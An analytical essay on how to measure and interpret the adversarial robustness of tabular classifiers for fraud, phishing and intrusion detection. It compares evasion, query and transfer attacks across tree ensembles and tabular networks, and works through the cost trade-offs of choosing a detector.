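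Rajhans and Khawarev's paper gives two values for the same forest on the phishing data under Square Attack, 0.793 in the main results and 0.769 in the retraining experiment. The difference of 0.024 is slightly larger than the forest's lead over XGBoost on NF-ToN-IoT. Their five repetitions changed the seed, the train-test split and the choice of attacked records together, which measures the total variation well but can't separate its sources.

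Testing whether one training method beats another requires retraining on different parts of the data. A common design splits the data in half five times and uses each half once for training and once for testing. The ten resulting comparisons share data, so adding up their counts as if they were independent would exaggerate the evidence. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) corrects for the overlap by combining the ten tables of counts into one smaller effective table. The paper tests this method on ordinary accuracy, but the same counts can record which inputs withstand an attack. For tree ensembles that train in seconds, computing the distances ten times would take most of the extra time.

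## From measured robustness to a judgement of safety

Suppose a careful test shows that model B has higher robust accuracy than model A, by more than chance could explain. Whether B is also safer to deploy depends on four further premises:

1. Real attackers have the access to the model that the threat model assumes.
2. They make the kinds of changes it permits.
3. They attack often enough for B's advantage on altered inputs to outweigh any disadvantage on ordinary ones.
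4. The two models' errors cost the same.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* skips some of these steps when it recommends a neural network over a random forest for detecting intrusions in practice. (The paper calls the network convolutional, but it consists of six fully connected layers.) It argues that attackers could plausibly make the changes it tested by adjusting the timing, size or number of packets, but later concedes that its attacks would all produce broken packets. The features also include each connection's identifier and timestamp, which Zaro removed from similar data because they can reveal the label. If the forest had learned when the researchers launched each attack, a slightly different timestamp might make it misclassify the connection. The network's advantage also almost disappears at the largest budget, where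 PGD left it with an accuracy of 28.7% and the forest with 28.0%.

The second premise partly concerns what an attack costs the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that this cost can matter more on tabular data than whether anyone would notice the change. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), linear, bagged and boosted models all had the same median evasion cost, because attackers could fool each with a few cheap changes, such as improving a site's security certificate. Switching between these model families would therefore not make a typical phishing page more expensive to disguise.

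### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, and a black-box attacker can at least query it. An attacker with no access can still attempt a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model on similar data, altering inputs until they fool the substitute, and then trying them on the target.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compared query attacks with transfer attacks on a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees. The query attacks included the Boundary Attack, which starts from a record with the wrong label and moves it towards the original, using only predicted labels. The transfer attacks were built on substitute models, which were neural networks. The table gives the range across the four ensembles, using the transfer attack that picked features by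 their importance in a separately trained forest.

| Dataset | Boundary Attack, success rate | Average queries per record | Transfer attack, success rate | Queries per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Twitter users | 100% | 275 to 310 | 71 to 86% | 1 |
| Intensive-care patients | 99 to 100% | 902 to 3,532 | 32 to 49% | 1 |
| Video transmission quality | 66 to 83% | 57,628 to 60,173 | 50% | 1 |

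The attacks had no common limit on how much they could change a record, so their success rates don't isolate the effect of the attacker's access to the model. On the Twitter data, query attacks changed about 103 features per record and transfer attacks changed about 7.

The number of queries an attack needs affects whether it would work in practice. A bank that blocks an account after ten refused payments would stop most of these query attacks, unless the attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. The block would not stop a transfer attack, which needs only one try.

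However, a transfer attack requires data. Itzhakev and colleagues gave the attacker as many training records as the target model had. Djilani and colleagues tested how much the attacker's data matters for the foundation model TabPFNv2, which relies on a set of labelled records. Their attacker used another copy of TabPFNv2 as the substitute.

| Labelled records the attacker has | Recall on loans | Recall on hospital data |
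|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | 70.5% |
| A tenth of the target's records | 46.0% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 records from the same dataset | 32.6% | 35.4% |
| Exactly the target's records | 9.2% | 30.8% |

Keeping the labelled records secret gave considerable protection on the loan data but little on the hospital data.

### Transfer attacks on trees

A tree ensemble has no useful gradients, but a transfer attack takes its gradients from a substitute model. In the two-feature example from the beginning, the network's gradient leads an attacker to lower both features, and lowering each by 0.051 flips both models' predictions. The trees misclassify the altered input because it lies in a box with a negative score, regardless of how the attacker found it.

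This also happens with real data if the two models have learned similar relationships between features and labels. In the intrusion study above, the records that fooled the forest were generated using the neural network.

Tabular foundation models are convenient substitutes because they need no training on the task. Djilani and colleagues altered records to fool TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and tested the altered records on the other seven models. Each cell gives recall in percent, first without an attack, then on the records made with TabPFNv2, and finally on those made with TabICL.

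| Target | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 / 30.8 / 34.8 | 95.9 / 82.2 / 86.5 | 49.3 / 29.0 / 27.7 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 32.7 / 36.8 | 97.4 / 53.1 / 61.3 | 80.4 / 57.3 / 56.7 |
| RLN | 68.1 / 24.7 / 32.9 | 94.4 / 81.3 / 72.5 | 77.5 / 76.0 / 75.3 |
| STG | 66.0 / 65.0 / 65.0 | 93.3 / 90.0 / 89.7 | 77.6 / 76.5 / 75.4 |
| TabNet | 67.5 / 30.4 / 41.5 | 93.4 / 70.5 / 67.0 | 79.7 / 47.4 / 59.0 |
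| TabTransformer | 70.2 / 50.2 / 56.1 | 93.6 / 66.4 / 70.3 | 75.5 / 72.3 / 69.9 |
| VIME | 67.1 / 47.5 / 55.5 | 92.5 / 93.8 / 89.7 | 72.3 / 69.2 / 68.6 |

Both tree models lost about half of their recall on the loan data. Djilani and colleagues conclude that these attacks work less well on the deep tabular networks, which is true on average, but RLN lost more recall on the loan data than either tree model, while STG lost almost none.

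The foundation models were not always the best substitutes. On the hospital data, records made with TabNet reduced the forest's recall to 11.9%, almost as low as the 11.0% from attacking the forest directly. But an attacker without access can't check in advance which substitute will work best.

The attacker's access can also change which model looks more robust. Under direct attack on the phishing data, XGBoost had slightly higher recall than RLN. On the records made with TabPFNv2, RLN's recall was 81.3% and XGBoost's was 53.1%. A bank or email provider that chose between these two models using only the direct attack results might pick the one that does worse against attackers without access.

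### How many attackers adapt

Suppose detector A catches 95% of ordinary fraud but only 30% of fraud adapted to evade detection, while detector B catches 85% and 60% respectively. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a drop as large as A's. Its best detector of malicious software packages, an XGBoost model, caught 95% of ordinary malicious packages but only 24% of those with disguised code.

Let q be the share of frauds that are adapted. The share that each detector catches is

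A: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.95 − 0.65q

B: 0.85(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.85 − 0.25q

B catches more frauds than A if 0.40q > 0.10, where q is the share of frauds that are adapted, so B is ahead when q is above 25%. If 10% of frauds are adapted, A catches 88.5% of all frauds and B catches 82.5%. If half are adapted, A catches 62.5% and B catches 72.5%.

False alarms can move this break-even point. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs $200 and a false alarm costs $10. If A flags 0.5% of honest payments and B flags 1%, B raises 495 more false alarms, which cost $4,950. B is then worth choosing only if

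1,000 · (0.40q − 0.10) · $200 > $4,950

which means q > 31%. The table shows how the break-even point depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | B is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| Equal false alarms and equal costs | 25% |
| B raises more false alarms, 1% of payments are fraudulent | 31% |
| B raises more false alarms, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent | 62% |
| B raises more false alarms, 1% of payments are fraudulent, a missed adapted fraud costs $600 | 12% |

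The 0.17% rate comes from one of the card-fraud datasets that Zeng and colleagues used. When fraud is this rare, the extra false alarms weigh much more heavily against B. Setting both detectors to the same false-alarm rate before measuring what they catch can simplify the comparison, as Zaro did with a target of 1%.

A bank can underestimate q if it counts only the frauds it has caught. Suppose a quarter of all frauds are adapted and the bank uses detector A. Of every 100 frauds committed, the bank catches about 71 ordinary ones and 7.5 adapted ones, so adapted frauds make up only 9.5% of those it catches. The bank also has to count the frauds that customers report later.

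The value of q can also depend on which detector the bank uses. Suppose a fraudster gains $200 from each undetected fraud, and adapting raises the average gain from $10 to $140 against A and from $30 to $80 against B. If adapting costs $100, fraudsters who know these figures would adapt to A, which would then catch 30% of their frauds, but not to B, which would catch 85%. The current share of adapted frauds may therefore be a poor guide to the share after the bank switches detectors.

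How a study measures financial loss also matters. Baviskar reports that attacks raised the expected loss on a loan portfolio by about 5%. The attacks didn't change how likely the borrowers were to default, so the increase must come from changes in the model's predictions. An applicant who wanted a loan would try to lower the predicted risk. Expected loss would then appear to fall, even if the lender was approving loans it should have refused.

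### Spotting altered records

A bank could also try to catch altered records before they reach the fraud detector. Zeng and colleagues tested a simple check that clips any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and found it unreliable as a defence. Their main attack changes each numerical feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so it will seldom push a typical value past that limit.

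Itzhakev and colleagues used better anomaly detectors, including an isolation forest, which detects records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They trained one for each class and compared every altered record with unaltered records from the class it now appeared to be in. The isolation forest flagged all the Boundary Attack's records on the Twitter data and 95 to 97% on the hospital data, but at most about a quarter on the video data.

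Transfer attacks were much harder to detect. One of them fooled a boosted model on 82% of the Twitter records, and the anomaly detectors flagged almost none of those records. The Boundary Attack had a higher success rate but would have achieved nothing against a bank that rejected every flagged record. None of these attacks was designed to avoid the anomaly detectors, so an attacker who knew about the detectors might do better.

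Anomaly detectors also raise false alarms, on up to 5% of honest records in this study. At that rate, a bank with 99,000 honest payments would have to check almost 5,000 of them. A fair test would treat the anomaly detector as part of the model, let the attacker try to get past both, and include the detector's false alarms in the costs.

### When the explanation changes but the label doesn't

Lenders and fraud investigators often want to know why a model made a prediction. SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, divides the model's score among the features. An attack can change this explanation without changing the predicted label.

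In the two-feature example, lowering x2 from 0.40 to 0.34 leaves both models' labels at +1. The contribution of x2 falls by 2 in the tree model, because the second tree switches from +1 to −1, and by 0.6 in the network. If x2 falls only to 0.36, the explanation of the tree model's score stays the same, while the contribution of x2 in the network falls by 0.4. Explanations of tree ensembles change in jumps as inputs cross thresholds, while those of networks usually change gradually.

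Baviskar found that the SHAP values of a credit-scoring network often shifted before its ability to rank defaulters above other borrowers got worse, and suggests using these shifts as an early warning. Testing the idea properly requires many small attack budgets, because at the study's usual budget of 0.05 the network's ranking score had already dropped from 0.735 to 0.658. The warning may fail for trees, since an attacker can move an input up to a threshold without changing the explanation. Rajhans and Khawarey examine the stability of explanations for both trees and networks.

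An adversarial record can still have a normal-looking explanation. Itzhakev and colleagues checked whether successful attacks produced SHAP values outside the range seen in unaltered records. For the random forest on hospital data, this check flagged at most 4% of successful attacks. For the forest on video data, it flagged 67% of the successful attacks from one query method and 88% from the other, but none from three of the transfer methods.

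### Poisoning, drift and new attacks

Robust accuracy describes how a fixed model performs on inputs from the same source as the test set. Evasion results therefore don't directly measure robustness to poisoning, which changes the model, or to natural drift, which changes the inputs it receives. A forest might withstand every change within the budget and still learn the wrong rule from a few hundred mislabelled payments. Djilani and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the foundation models' labelled examples and leave poisoning to future work.

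Evasion tests are also a poor guide to new kinds of attack. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known network attacks in place of new ones. To check whether this would work, Zaro left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data and measured how much of that family each model detected at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Model | Altered known attacks, lowest result at budgets up to 0.2 | Attack families absent from training |
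|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer, a network for tables | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The two tree ensembles were equally robust to evasion but differed by 36 points on new attack families. The evasion results alone gave no reason to prefer the forest.

Zaro also trained three of the models on the earliest 70% of the traffic and tested them on the latest 30%. The convolutional network's detection rate under attack fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while the tree ensembles' rates fell by less than two percentage points. False-alarm rates rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%, so operators would have received about 50% more false alarms even from a model that still caught most attacks.

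### Are worst-case tests realistic?

One objection to all these tests is that few real attackers know the whole model and find the best possible change. Djilani and colleagues accept that their setting may not represent most practical attacks, but justify it as the hardest case for a defender.

The worst case is worth testing because the defender then doesn't have to guess how skilled the attackers are. If a model provably withstands every permitted change on 90% of records, nobody restricted to those changes can fool it on more than 10%, whatever they know about the model. However, a poor worst-case result doesn't show that real attackers will succeed, and the models can rank differently against attackers with less access, as XGBoost and RLN did. It therefore makes sense to run a transfer attack as well if outsiders can't see or query the model.

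The objection is stronger when the changes are impossible. Silva and colleagues warn that counting impossible records can make a model look more vulnerable than it is. In their experiment, though, the boosted-tree model scored an average of 83 out of 100 against attacks that ignored the rules for valid records and only 65 against attacks that followed them. One rule-following attack changed the predictions for 89% of 1,000 records in 0.17 seconds. This attack could alter a connection's protocol and state, so some of the changed records may describe traffic that no longer does what the attacker wants. It would be worth checking this before calling the model unsafe.

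The model's worst-case score of 13 uses only the most effective attacks, while its average of 65 also includes ZOO, which didn't change any predictions. An attacker who can try several methods has no reason to stick with one that fails.
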